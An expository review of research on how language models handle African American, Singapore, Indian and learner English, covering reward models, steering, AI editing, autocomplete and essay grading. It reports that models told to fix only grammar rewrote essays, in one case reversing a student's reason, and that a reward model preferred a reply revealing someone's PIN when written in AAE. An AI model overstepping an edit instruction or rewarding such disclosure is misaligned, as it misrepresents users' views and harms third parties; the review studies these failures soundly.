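Each change is in nats per token. Training might make *who keep* less likely no matter who is asking, so the bonus includes the second bracket to isolate the part of the change that depends on the user.

For OLMo-2-7B, the preference stage had a bonus of −0.018 per token for AAE, which adds up to −1.8 over a 100-token reply. Since e^−1.8 is about 0.17, the odds of an AAE reply over a standard one when the user writes AAE are about a sixth of what they would be if training had shifted them as it did for a standard English user. The bonus for British spelling was 0.002, too small to distinguish from zero. Preference training made British spelling rarer by about the same amount for British and American users, but it lowered the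 odds of an AAE reply most when the user was writing AAE.

The AAE bonus was negative in nine of the ten models. After adjusting for the length of each matching reply and how probable it already was, Kou and colleagues found that British and Australian spelling scored higher than AAE and Singapore English in all ten models, by an average of 0.020 nats per token. The stage favours these spellings only relative to AAE and Singapore English, since in most of the models it did little or nothing to encourage British spelling.

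This result is interesting but fairly fragile. Without the adjustment, the contrast reverses in OLMo-2-32B. The researchers also added this test after registering their plan. In the test they had planned, the effect went the same way in nine models but was clearly above zero in only two. Their main prediction was that the gap between prestigious and stigmatized varieties in the *replies* would grow during the preference stage, but the gap shrank in all ten models, as it had to once the models had stopped matching almost everything.

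The comparison also mixes social prestige with the type of language difference. *Colour* differs only in spelling, while *who keep dragging you* differs in grammar. If training penalizes unfamiliar grammar and ignores spelling, the result would look much the same even if prestige had no effect. Singapore English particles such as *lah* partly address this problem, since they are words rather than grammar, and they and British spelling got opposite signs in seven of the ten models. A better test would use a stigmatized variety that differs only in spelling, or a prestigious one with its own grammar.

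It is also unclear what the models learned this from. Kou and colleagues' software found AAE or Singapore English features in fewer than 1 percent of the prompts in the preference data they checked. When a prompt did contain AAE, the preferred and rejected replies used about the same amount of it. The models probably learned to write standard English for everyone because nearly all the example replies and preferred replies were written in it. Raters don't seem to have seen and rejected many AAE replies.

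### Do reward models mark AAE down?

Other developers do use a separate reward model in preference training. If that model gives AAE lower scores, the chatbot will learn to avoid AAE. The findings of the two main studies seem to conflict on whether this happens.

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse reply. They used rules to convert the prompts and replies into AAE, including spellings that reflect pronunciation, and checked whether the models still scored the better reply higher. All 17 did so less often, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. In one case, the user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. A reward model scored the refusal higher in standard English, but in AAE it gave the higher score to the reply that revealed the number.

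All 17 models also scored the same reply higher in standard English than in AAE, by between 0.44 and 1.03 standard deviations. If these substantial differences hold for natural AAE, any chatbot trained with one of these models would learn to avoid it.

But these results may not hold for natural AAE. Mire and colleagues also tested reward models on 2,365 pairs of texts, mostly tweets, in which people had written both versions. Six models scored standard English higher, nine scored AAE higher, and two showed no clear difference. One explanation is that the rule-made AAE reads awkwardly. AAE speakers rated earlier output from the pronunciation rules 3 out of 5 for naturalness. A reward model that gives clumsy writing lower scores would then appear to be penalizing AAE. The human-written test is also flawed, because the reward models had to score each text as a response without a prompt.

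Yang tested ten newer reward models on the reasoning questions from *The Dialect Tax* and found no consistent preference. Averaged over the ten models, scores favoured standard English on programming questions (by 0.43) and AAE on logic (0.08) and planning (0.14), with no significant difference on maths. All the effects were small. Overall, five models favoured standard English, three favoured AAE, and two favoured neither. Two reward models from the same developer, built on the base and chat versions of the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, had opposite preferences.

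Yang also scored single tokens as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. Tokens found only in the AAE texts, such as *lil*, scored higher than tokens found only in the standard ones, such as *regardless*. This result is hard to interpret because neither word makes much sense as an answer.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Yang's test changed the question and kept the answer identical, while Mire and colleagues changed the reply. The reply is what matters for how a chatbot learns to write, since preference training compares replies to the same request. A bonus or penalty that goes to every answer to an AAE question therefore largely cancels out, which makes Yang's results weak evidence against the idea that preference training pushes models towards standard English. The evidence for that idea comes mainly from the rule-made texts of Mire and colleagues,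 with some support from the negative AAE bonus in Kou and colleagues' study, which also used rule-made texts. Scoring natural AAE replies to real prompts would help settle the question.

### Can training change the default?

One possible remedy is to add preference pairs in which the better reply matches the user's variety of English. Kou and colleagues retrained OLMo-2-1B, their smallest model, on 120,000 ordinary pairs plus varying numbers of pairs in which an AAE or Singapore English reply was preferred to a standard English one. Adding 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 such pairs made no difference to dialect features that the added pairs didn't contain. Adding 60,000, a third of the total, raised the convergence ratio for those features by 0.043 on average, but the results varied widely across the four training runs. The model also began using AAE and Singapore English features in replies to people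 who had written in standard English.

Their second attempt, calibrated accommodation pairs, uses three kinds of pair:

- After a request in AAE or Singapore English, a reply with about as many of the variety's features as the request beats a standard reply.
- After the same request, that reply also beats an exaggerated one with features in every sentence.
- After a request in standard English, a standard reply beats the exaggerated one.

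The first kind of pair was twice as common as each of the others. The table compares the results with the one-sided pairs and with a control that had only ordinary standard English pairs.

| Measure | Control | One-sided pairs | Calibrated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence ratio on features not in the pairs | 0.002 | 0.045 | 0.176 |
| Features per 100 words, to standard English users | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.01 |
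| Features per 100 words, after a request for standard English | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| AAE features, as a share of the user's rate | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Singapore English features, as a share of the user's rate | 0.00 | 2.59 | 0.79 |
| Score on a test of following instructions (%) | 58.4 | 58.0 | 60.4 |

The calibrated pairs did better on most measures. Replies to standard English users no longer included dialect features the users hadn't used, replies to Singapore English users no longer exaggerated the dialect, and the model followed instructions at least as well as before. Replies to AAE users still had only about a sixth as many of the trained features as the requests. When the researchers left out the pairs that penalize exaggeration, the convergence ratio rose by 0.583 over the control, but dialect features also rose to more than 7 per 100 words in replies to people who had explicitly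 asked for standard English.

The third row of the table is the most relevant to schools. Even with the calibrated pairs, users who wrote in AAE or Singapore English and asked for an answer in standard English still got some of the variety's features. A student might well make that request before handing in an essay. The method failed three of the five criteria the researchers had set in advance, including the one for such requests. On a larger model, Qwen3-8B, it raised the convergence ratio by only 0.017, below their minimum of 0.02. The experiment is promising, but it used a very small model, and the method is not yet ready for classroom products.

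### Steering a finished model

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) takes another approach that leaves the model's training unchanged. It begins with an audit of six open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers collected 17,479 tweets from a corpus of AAE, used Gemini to translate them into standard English, and split each version into a beginning and a continuation. After the AAE beginning "But I ain't doing no dishes", *I'm going to stay in my room* was more predictable than *Imma stay in my room* for five of the six models. Over the whole corpus, the standard continuations were more predictable for all six, even after an AAE beginning. The preference for standard English was strongest with double negatives such as *ain't nobody*.

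"Silently correct" is a strong title for an audit that mostly measures which of two continuations a model assigns a higher probability, without having it edit anyone's text. Another language model also wrote the standard versions, which probably made them more predictable than tweets people write. The results were less uniform when the models chose between continuations in a multiple-choice question. After an AAE beginning, Phi-4 picked the standard continuation 60 percent of the time, while Gemma-3 picked the AAE one 63 percent of the time. Cutting the tweets at their midpoint instead raised Phi-4's choice of AAE from 40 to 60 percent, since a badly placed cut leaves missing or repeated words where the two halves meet. The preference for standard English in the probabilities persisted through these changes, so it is the more trustworthy result.

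The remedy is activation steering. As a model reads, each of its layers turns the text into a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers recorded these for 7,000 tweets in both versions and averaged the difference at each layer, which gave them a "dialect direction" pointing from standard English to AAE. To find out where it mattered, they scrambled the AAE words in the model's input and restored the original activations one layer at a time. They chose the four layers where this did most to bring back a preference for AAE continuations. Then, while the model was running, they added a little of the direction at each of those layers:

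new activations = old activations + strength × layer weight × dialect direction

The model's parameters stay as they were, so it is easy to turn steering off again.

When a text began in AAE, steering raised the models' rate of choosing an AAE continuation by 18 to 24 percentage points, to between 50 and 66 percent. A light form of retraining raised it by 6 to 12 points. When a text began in standard English, the rate of choosing the standard continuation changed by at most 3 points. Perplexity on standard English text rose by less than 5 percent for five of the models, but by 19.4 percent for Phi-3, which is a real drawback. Scores on general knowledge and maths changed by at most 2.5 points.

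Three native AAE speakers compared steered and ordinary continuations for 200 beginnings without knowing which was which. They judged the steered continuation a better match for the dialect 73 percent of the time and the ordinary one 10 percent. They flagged the steered text as exaggerated 5 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for the ordinary text. This is the best evidence in favour of the method, although all three speakers belonged to the research team. Before any steering, Gemma-3 picked AAE after AAE beginnings 63 percent of the time in the audit but only 43 percent of the time on the 2,000 tweets reserved for testing steering. This gap is puzzling because both sets come from the same corpus and a difference that large is very unlikely to be chance.

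Someone also has to decide when to steer a model toward a user's variety of English. People disagree about whether a model should reply in that variety at all, and even those who think it should would want this only for some users and some tasks.

None of this work tests learner English. Its texts come from established varieties or from rules that imitate them, and no model was given a learner's sentence such as *Last year, I write a letter*. A student who writes this way very probably gets a reply in standard English, and probably welcomes it when trying to learn the standard. The remedies could even make things worse for learners. A model trained to match its users would have to distinguish an AAE speaker's *she want* from a learner's, and it could mistake a newcomer from China for an AAE speaker and reply in AAE.

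## What happens to students' wording when a model edits it?

Since models write standard English by default, a student who asks a chatbot to "fix my English" should expect edits in that direction. How much of the student's own wording survives depends partly on the kind of help. Take an invented paragraph by a sixteen-year-old who has moved from Pune to New Jersey:

> My grandmother never went to school, but she teached my mother to read. Last week our school preponed the exams by ten days. Nobody asked the students who work in the evenings. My grandmother would have asked. So I think students should vote on the timetable.

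*Teached* is a learner's error, like *writed*. *Preponed*, meaning "moved to an earlier date", is an everyday word in India. Starting with a grandmother and leaving the claim until the last sentence is a rhetorical choice, though many American teachers would want the claim first.

Proofreading corrects mistakes and leaves the rest alone. Rewriting recasts whole sentences to make them clearer, smoother or more formal. Inline suggestion is the grey text that Gmail and some word processors show ahead of the cursor, which the writer can accept by pressing a key. Each would treat the paragraph differently:

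| Kind of help | *teached* | *preponed* | The grandmother |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofreading | Becomes *taught* | Stays, unless the tool takes American English as its norm | Stays |
| Rewriting | Becomes *taught*, or goes | Becomes *moved forward* | Shrinks or goes, and the claim moves to the top |
| Inline suggestion | The student may never type it | The student may never type it | May turn into a stock phrase, such as *always believed in education* |

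*Moved forward* is arguably a step down from *preponed*, since some readers take it to mean later.

Inline suggestions are the hardest to study because they leave no earlier draft. A student who types *My grandmother* and accepts the suggestion *always believed in education* may leave out that the grandmother never went to school but taught her daughter to read. Researchers therefore need a second group that writes without suggestions, whereas for editing they can compare the same text before and after.

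### "Only fix the grammar"

Models asked to proofread a text often rewrite it. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT. Each student revised their essay after getting comments from an expert. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Claude Haiku model, and asked for changes ranging from "minimal" edits and grammar fixes to expanding the essay.

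Even when asked for minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31 to 56 percent and increased adjectives by 40 to 87 percent. The students' own revisions typically changed any part of speech by less than 5 percent. The researchers also compared how often each word appeared before and after a general revision, on a scale where 0 means both versions use the same words equally often. The students' revisions scored about 0.2 to 0.3. Claude Haiku, which changed the essays least of the three models, averaged 0.476, and GPT-5 mini scored nearly three times as high as the students.

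One student concluded that America might not be ready for self-driving cars, because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". When instructed to correct grammar, Claude Haiku changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but kept the conclusion, so the reason now contradicts the conclusion. It also deleted the student's *perhaps*. Neither place had a grammatical error.

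That is a hand-picked example, and the paper's main measure doesn't show how common such reversals are. It tracks how far each essay moves in an embedding model's space, and a change of style can move an essay even if its argument stays the same. The expert comments probably don't explain the extra changes, even though some were about content and so gave a model told to fix grammar a reason to do more. When the comments were left out, the increase in emotional language was larger. The three models are small ones from 2025, and a stronger model may follow a narrow instruction better.

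### *Kindly* and *Respected Sir*

Regional usage is harder to judge than grammar, because a word like *preponed* is a mistake only to someone who takes American or British English as the norm. In *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?*, Navneet (2026) ran 1,490 texts with features of Indian, Singapore or Nigerian English through five models, using three prompts, which produced 22,350 outputs. The models were 1.9 times as likely to remove conventions of politeness, such as *Respected Sir* at the start of a letter, as distinctive vocabulary. Explicitly asking the models to preserve cultural features reduced the losses by 29 percent.

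Navneet calls this "cultural ghosting". Bharati and colleagues, in a 2026 paper on South Asian English that Kou and colleagues cite, call it "dialect erasure". Both terms imply harm, but Navneet counted only words and phrases, in texts that already contained many regional ones. An ordinary essay from Mumbai or Lagos contains fewer regional expressions, so a model's edits can remove fewer.

Navneet also describes a paradox in which the models preserve meaning while removing the markers, with an average similarity of 0.748 between the original and edited text. That score isn't obviously high. The human rewrites of AAE tweets that Yang checked scored 0.92, although scores from different embedding models aren't strictly comparable. Removing *Respected Sir* from a letter also removes a little of its meaning, since the phrase expresses deference.

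Editing by a model also weakens less visible traces of a writer's first language. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) had models rewrite research abstracts, with instructions ranging from light proofreading to full editing for fluency, and then had a classifier guess each author's first language. The classifier did worse after rewriting in every period studied and with every rewriting model. Among the oldest abstracts, it recognised only 11 percent of those by British authors after the rewrite. It recognised more of the American ones than before, which suggests that it had started to label other people's abstracts American. These results are an upper bound on the effect in practice, because every abstract in the test went through a model.

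The student could ask for edits that respect Indian English, but models do this badly. In *Generative AI and linguistic diversity in academic writing and publishing*, a written discussion among five sociolinguists by Ugwuanyi, Mair and colleagues, Maria Kuteeva asked ChatGPT to put an abstract into Nigerian English. The result begins "People wey dey do research", which is much closer to Nigerian Pidgin than to anything a Nigerian academic would send to a journal. Christian Mair found that models couldn't keep up British spelling for more than a few paragraphs.

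Holt, Held and Yang found in *Perceptions of Language Technology Failures from South Asian English Speakers* that South Asian English speakers were more likely than speakers of standard American English to recall language technology failing them.

### Pizza, sushi and Christmas

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) ran the most informative experiment on inline suggestions, reported in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*. They randomly assigned 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write with or without suggestions from GPT-4o. Everyone wrote four short texts in English: one each about their favourite food, celebrity, and festival or holiday, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. For participants with suggestions, one of up to ten words appeared whenever they paused, and they could press Tab to accept it.

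The first food GPT-4o suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. For the Indian writers, the first celebrity it suggested was never the one they wrote about. It adapted once they typed something that pointed to India.

| Measure | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity between Indian and American texts | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Accuracy of a classifier guessing the writer's country, all texts | 90.6% | 83.5% |
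| The same, emails only | 82.9% | 60.0% |
| Average time per text, Indian writers | 278 seconds | 180 seconds |
| Average time per text, American writers | 232 seconds | 161 seconds |

The emails were requests for leave, which don't have to mention food or festivals, so the classifier must have relied mainly on how people wrote. When people wrote with suggestions, it was right 60 percent of the time, barely better than the 55 percent it would have scored by always guessing "Indian". However, only 65 emails were written with suggestions.

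Most of the movement was towards American style. When only the Indian writers had suggestions, their texts moved 0.22 standard deviations towards the Americans' unaided texts, compared with 0.12 in the other direction when only the Americans had them. Both effects are small. The evidence is also weaker than the reported p-values suggest, because the similarity tests treat thousands of pairs of texts as independent even though all the pairs come from the same 118 people.

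GPT-4o's suggestions didn't significantly reduce errors in the Indian writers' texts when Agarwal and colleagues checked them with a program that applies more than 6,000 grammar rules, so error correction probably doesn't explain the changes in wording. In the examples they print, the texts written with suggestions are less specific. One person writing about Diwali without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps, while another, with suggestions, mentioned lights, sweets, gifts and "happiness and warmth". Biryani was described as "in Malabar style", with nutmeg, without suggestions, and as having "rich flavors and spices" with them.

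It is less clear whether people also changed their *choices*. Three of the 36 Indian writers with suggestions named sushi as their favourite food, compared with none of the 24 without. With suggestions, 44 percent picked an Indian public figure, compared with 54 percent without. Differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

The participants were adults and most had degrees, so they don't represent ninth-grade English learners. Autocomplete may well pull AAE speakers toward standard wording in a similar way, because it suggests likely continuations, and the models in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* favoured standard ones even after AAE.

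### A narrower range of styles

Model editing could also make a class's essays harder to tell apart, and a teacher who saw only one of them couldn't notice. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro polish 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 research abstracts from before ChatGPT. The content stayed much the same, but polishing cut the variance in the writing's complexity (how widely the texts spread around their average) by 21 to 50 percent.

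The researchers also found that after ChatGPT's release, variance declined in Reddit stories, local news and computer science abstracts. It is hard to say how much of the decline is due to chatbots, because the abstracts had already been growing more alike for years, and in the news articles the amount of AI text did not significantly predict the decline.

Some social scientists think the uniformity is partly deliberate and call it "homogeneity by design". Companies sell chatbots as business tools, and businesses want predictable output. Microsoft's Tay, a chatbot from 2016, was far less predictable, and trolls soon had it posting racist messages. The commercial motive is plausible, but ordinary training could also produce a uniform style without anyone intending it.

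"Digital accents" are statistical links between how people write and their region, class, gender or ethnicity. Some are obvious, such as Spanish words in a college application essay, and others only show up when a computer compares thousands of texts. The links can be very weak. In scientific abstracts, men and women differ on average in how often they use the past tense, but the spread within each group is nearly 50 times as large as that difference. Still, if groups write differently on average, a tool that pushes everyone towards one style changes some people's writing more than others', as the suggestions did with the Indian writers.

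Schools were steering students' wording toward standard English long before chatbots. In early 2024, researchers asked 259 teachers in US schools with Spanish–English dual-language programs how acceptable African American English and other non-standard varieties were at each stage of a piece of writing. Sixty-five called them "extremely acceptable" for brainstorming and 58 for drafting, and the number kept falling up to the published version. Their answers about mixing Spanish and English followed a similar pattern. These teachers work with bilingual students every day, so teachers elsewhere may well be stricter. But a student who runs a first draft through a chatbot gets standard English earlier than many of these teachers would ask for it.

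### What multilingual writers gain

The student from Pune is better off with *taught*. The correction removes nothing the student would want to keep, and a reader who stumbles over *teached* may pay less attention to the argument about the timetable.

The clearest measured gain is speed. In Agarwal and colleagues' study, Indian participants finished each text in 35 percent less time with suggestions, and Americans in about 30 percent less. The difference between the groups wasn't statistically significant. The paper's abstract reports greater gains for Americans, but that is true only per accepted suggestion. Indian writers accepted more suggestions (25 percent, against 19 percent for Americans) and had to modify them in slightly more of their texts, so each suggestion helped them less. For a student with a deadline, the total time saved seems more relevant.

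These figures call for caution because participants earned $2 however long they took, which gave them a reason to accept words they didn't much like. The researchers also measured productivity in words per second, so higher productivity didn't necessarily mean better writing.

Suggestions also gave Indian writers a more varied vocabulary. The Indian texts repeated words more than the American ones did when written without suggestions, but the difference disappeared when writers had them. This is an example of homogenisation, as Agarwal and colleagues say, but many English teachers would call it an improvement. It would be a bigger improvement if the writers could still use the new words without help a week later, but the experiment didn't test that.

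Other claimed benefits include better-organised essays, a larger vocabulary and more positive feelings about writing. *The Genie is Out of the Bottle* (Veselka, Cristancho and Ott, 2026) cites several studies for each. But these benefits come from various uses of chatbots, including feedback, so they are not all due to editing.

AI editing can help researchers get published. Iker Erdocia, one of the sociolinguists in Ugwuanyi and colleagues, argues that it is particularly useful to early-career and multilingual researchers and to people whose institutions give them little support. This makes sense, since a poorly funded department can't pay a human editor. However, Erdocia remains agnostic about the larger claim that AI is democratising research. Stanford HAI's *How Language Bias Persists in Scientific Publishing Despite AI Tools* (2025) reports on work by two Stanford researchers that gives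 some reason for caution, because prejudice against non-native writers remains even though language models help authors past some barriers.

Gruber (2026) denies that AI is an equaliser at all. The chapter's title, *AI Will Empower Non-Native English Writers to Master "Standard Academic English"*, states the belief it argues against. Gruber points out that some tools over-correct, and that people writing in a later-learned language may not notice the over-corrections. This is a good reason not to accept every edit, but a weaker reason to avoid AI editing altogether, because reviewers of English-language publications will expect the standard whether or not a writer uses a chatbot. Gruber also concedes that a uniform style may suit the natural sciences.

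### "Sounding better or sounding like me"

An edit can change a student's text without harming the student. Almost anyone would consider the reversed sentence about self-driving cars harmful, because the student would be handing in a reason they don't believe. Replacing *preponed* might hurt the writer in a personal essay but help in a letter to an American landlord. To find out whether writers lose something they value, researchers have to ask them or compare what they wrote with what they meant.

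In a second experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues had 100 people write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use GPT-4o mini as they liked. The 27 who relied on it heavily rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than people without access did, but were about as satisfied with the result. The other 28, who used it for information or advice or hardly used it at all, gave answers much like those of people without access.

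This is some of the better evidence on voice, but it has a serious weakness. The researchers randomly assigned access to the model, but participants chose how heavily to use it. People who cared less about the essay may have used the model more and also felt less attached to the result. The same problem affects the finding that heavy users took a neutral position 69 percent more often, since someone with no strong opinion about money and happiness has more reason to let a chatbot write the essay.

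All 100 participants were also native English speakers living in the United States. Multilingual writers might mind the loss of voice more, because they have more distinctive wording to lose, or they might mind it less if the model's version says what they had been struggling to say. Abdulhai and colleagues cite earlier research in which students who struggled with writing were more likely to adopt AI text wholesale, so the question matters a lot for English learners.

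The literature on multilingual writers' voices rests largely on interviews and theory. Veselka and colleagues quote a 2024 study by Wang on the choice "between sounding better or sounding like me," but their own evidence is interviews with 15 multilingual educators in Canada about their experience as writers and their hopes and fears for students. Interviews are a good way to learn what a loss of voice might feel like, but they can't show how many students experience it or whether editing caused it. Gruber argues from theory and other people's research that AI can weaken a writer's voice.

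Individual accounts also differ. Sayra Cristancho, one of the three researchers behind the Canadian interviews, writes in English as a second language. She uses AI to adjust structure and grammar, but watches for places where it misses subtleties in her meaning. Esther Airemionkhale, a Nigerian doctoral researcher in Ugwuanyi and colleagues' discussion, is wary of AI and rarely writes with it, for fear of losing her voice. Chatbots have still changed her wording, because she avoids the word *delve* in case reviewers might take it as a sign of AI, a worry that AI detectors can only increase.

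## Do model graders mark multilingual students down?

A student can refuse a chatbot's edits, but usually has no say in whether a model grades the essay. A teacher can paste thirty essays and a rubric into a chatbot and quickly get scores, and testing companies were scoring essays by computer long before chatbots. If a model gives a lower score to sound reasoning because the English is unfamiliar, the student may never learn why the grade was lower.

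### From rubric to score

A rubric describes what an essay must do to earn each score. The two main ways to get a model to apply a rubric are prompting and fine-tuning.

Prompting a model to grade essays requires only written instructions. In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4o that it was an educator grading essays from grades 6 to 12. They gave it the rubric and three sample essays that people had scored 1, 3 and 6, and asked it to work step by step towards a score.

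Fine-tuning means training the model further on essays that people have already scored. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) used a version of Google's Gemma 3 fine-tuned on 480 TOEFL essays. Each training example paired the rubric, the question and the essay with the human score, and the model learned to reply with only a number, such as 3.5. Fine-tuning takes more work than prompting but tends to give better results. *Comparing GPT-based approaches in automated writing evaluation* (2025) found that fine-tuned GPT models consistently did better than GPT-4 models that had only a prompt. But a fine-tuned model learns to reproduce its raters' scoring, including any unfairness in it.

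(Many grading tools also write comments. A fair score can come with unfair comments, so the two need separate tests.)

To check a model grader, researchers compare its scores with human ones. Counting exact matches isn't enough, because giving a 2 to an essay that deserves a 5 is much worse than giving it a 4. Quadratic weighted kappa therefore penalizes each disagreement by the square of its size:

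κ = 1 − Σ(i − j)²Oᵢⱼ / Σ(i − j)²Eᵢⱼ

Here Oᵢⱼ is the number of essays that got score i from humans and score j from the model. Eᵢⱼ is the number expected to get those scores by chance, which is the number of essays humans scored i times the number the model scored j, divided by the total number of essays. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0.

Gayed's results make a convenient example because they use only three scores, or bands:

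| Human band | Model: low | Model: medium | Model: high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 766 | 562 | 2 |
| Medium | 268 | 5,579 | 721 |
| High | 0 | 1,134 | 3,068 |

The model was one band off on 2,685 essays and two bands off on 2. A one-band error counts as 1 and a two-band error as 4, for a total of 2,693. Chance would produce a total of 9,048, so kappa is 1 − 2,693/9,048, or about 0.702.

The standardized mean difference (SMD) shows whether a model is lenient or harsh on average:

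SMD = (mean model score − mean human score) / standard deviation of the scores

If the model averages 3.2, the human raters average 3.0 and the standard deviation is 0.8, the SMD is +0.25.

*Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?* (Kwako and Ormerod, 2024) gives 0.7 as the usual minimum for kappa and 0.15 as the usual maximum for the SMD. A model can meet both standards and still treat groups differently. If it scores half the students 0.3 standard deviations too high and the other half 0.3 too low, the overall SMD is zero.

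### When is a gap a bias?

Human raters placed 61 percent of the TOEFL essays by German speakers in the high band, but only 17 percent of those by Japanese speakers. German, unlike Japanese, is closely related to English, so a real difference in proficiency is quite plausible. A model that gave both groups the same average would probably be unfair to the German speakers. Lower scores for one group are therefore not enough to show that a model is biased.

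The usual solution is to compare essays that got the same human score, as Kwako and Ormerod do by weighting their data. Any gap that remains between groups is a difference between how the model and the human raters treat them.

This method can miss a model's bias because the human scores may also be biased. If raters mark a group down, a model that copies their scores exactly will show no gap, and a fairer model will look too lenient toward that group. Cavnar found that instructors' unstated criteria tended to be monolingual, which gives some reason to worry about this.

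Matching essays by human score can also create a gap where there is no bias. Human scores include some luck, since another pair of raters might have given the same essay half a point more or less. Suppose most essays by one group deserve a 3 and most by another deserve a 5. An essay that got a 4 is then more likely to be a 3 with generous raters if it came from the first group, and a 5 with harsh raters if it came from the second. A perfectly accurate model would therefore score the first group's 4s lower than the second group's. This makes a small gap after matching weak evidence of bias, though a large gap is harder to explain without bias.

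### Twelve thousand TOEFL essays

Gayed's study, from July 2026, compares writers by first language. It covers 12,100 TOEFL essays from 2006 and 2007, with 1,100 by speakers of each of 11 first languages. These appear to be the same essays that Gururangan and colleagues ran through their copy of the GPT-3 filter. The essays cover eight topics, none of which appeared in the model's training essays. The public data gives the human scores only as low (1 to 2), medium (2.5 to 3.5) or high (4 to 5). The model gave scores in half-point steps, and Gayed sorted them into the same bands.

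Overall, the model agreed reasonably well with the human raters. It assigned the same band as they did to 78 percent of the essays, and kappa was between 0.677 and 0.730 on all eight topics.

But within every band, essays by speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish got higher scores than essays by speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The gap was 0.21 points for low-band essays, 0.33 for medium and 0.30 for high. The model would produce a gap of 0.30 if it gave three in five essays from one group an extra half point.

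The last column of this table shows, in standard deviations, how far each group's scores were above or below the average for essays that human graders put in the same band.

| First language | Essays humans placed in the high band (%) | Share of those the model placed lower (%) | Offset within bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 61.2 | 14.4 | +0.55 |
| Hindi | 58.4 | 20.2 | +0.29 |
| French | 41.8 | 20.7 | +0.32 |
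| Spanish | 41.6 | 24.9 | +0.11 |
| Turkish | 35.8 | 25.6 | −0.01 |
| Telugu | 31.5 | 31.4 | −0.10 |
| Italian | 28.5 | 29.4 | −0.01 |
| Chinese | 25.0 | 42.5 | −0.23 |
| Korean | 23.0 | 42.3 | −0.34 |
| Arabic | 18.1 | 40.7 | −0.24 |
| Japanese | 17.1 | 48.4 | −0.34 |

Among essays that human raters placed in the high band, the model put about 48% of those by Japanese speakers in a lower band, compared with about 14% of those by German speakers. If a university required a high-band essay and replaced its human raters with this model, about half of the Japanese applicants who would have met the requirement would miss it.

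The same offset makes the model look more accurate on weak essays by East Asian writers. It agreed with the human raters on 66 percent of their low-band essays and 48 percent of those by European writers, and rated nearly all the others medium. Looking only at the share of correct bands, a reader could easily conclude that the model was worst at scoring Europeans.

Gayed offers two explanations and can't rule out either. One is that essays within a band differ in quality. If German speakers' high-band essays mostly deserve a 5 and Japanese speakers' mostly deserve a 4, the model is right to score the German speakers higher. This would also help explain the demotions, because scoring an essay half a point too low turns a 4 into a 3.5, which is a medium score, but leaves a 5 in the high band. The other explanation is bias. The model may respond to sentence structure, organization or errors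 typical of a first language in ways that the rubric doesn't justify.

The table gives some evidence that the groups' essays really do differ in quality. The offsets closely follow the human raters' ranking of the groups (rank correlation about 0.96). Hindi speakers come near the top and Italian speakers in the middle, so proficiency seems to describe the pattern better than a contrast between Europe and East Asia. If a group has more essays in the high band, its essays are probably also better on average within each band. But a biased model could produce the same pattern. It might have learned that certain habits common among German speakers tend to go with high scores, then rewarded those habits in essays that didn't deserve it. The raters' original half-point scores would do much to settle this, but they aren't public.

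Differences in the number of training essays from each language group don't explain the offsets. Korean and Spanish speakers wrote similar numbers of the 480 training essays (56 and 52), but their offsets went in opposite directions. Chinese speakers wrote the most, 83, and their essays still scored below average for their bands.

Other scoring systems have behaved differently. Gayed describes a study by Liu, Qi and Lu (2025), who fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and tested it on 880 of the TOEFL essays, written by speakers of Chinese, French, German and Spanish. The model was more lenient than the human raters towards all four groups, and most lenient towards German speakers, with an SMD of +0.29, about twice the usual limit. A Chinese speaker competing with a German speaker for a university place could therefore lose out, even though the model marked neither group down. The researchers had trained the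 model on 2,640 essays by the same four groups on the same topics, so its leniency might not carry over to new topics.

Automated graders can also score multilingual students too high. According to The Hechinger Report, a 2012 study found that e-rater, an older scoring program from ETS (which runs the TOEFL), tended to inflate the scores of test-takers from Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong. More recently, ETS researchers found that ChatGPT scored essays by Asian American students more harshly than human raters did. Many Asian Americans speak English as their first language, so the two findings aren't about the same people, but they suggest that each system needs its own fairness check.

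### The same answer in different English

Researchers can change an answer's English and keep its content, so that any difference in quality between groups of students doesn't affect the comparison. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote 60 answers in standard English, 20 each for maths, programming and essay questions. They then rewrote each answer in three ways, with grammar errors, with informal language and with non-native phrasing (such as *2x is becoming 8*). Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B graded all the versions out of 10, with explicit instructions not to penalize grammar, style or non-standard English.

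The essays lost marks anyway:

| Change to the essay | Points lost, Llama | Points lost, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |

None of the changes had a significant effect in programming, and only one did in maths, where Qwen took off 0.40 points for non-native phrasing. This makes sense because an answer like *x = 4* is right or wrong however the student explains it, whereas an essay has no such answer to check and makes its argument through its wording.

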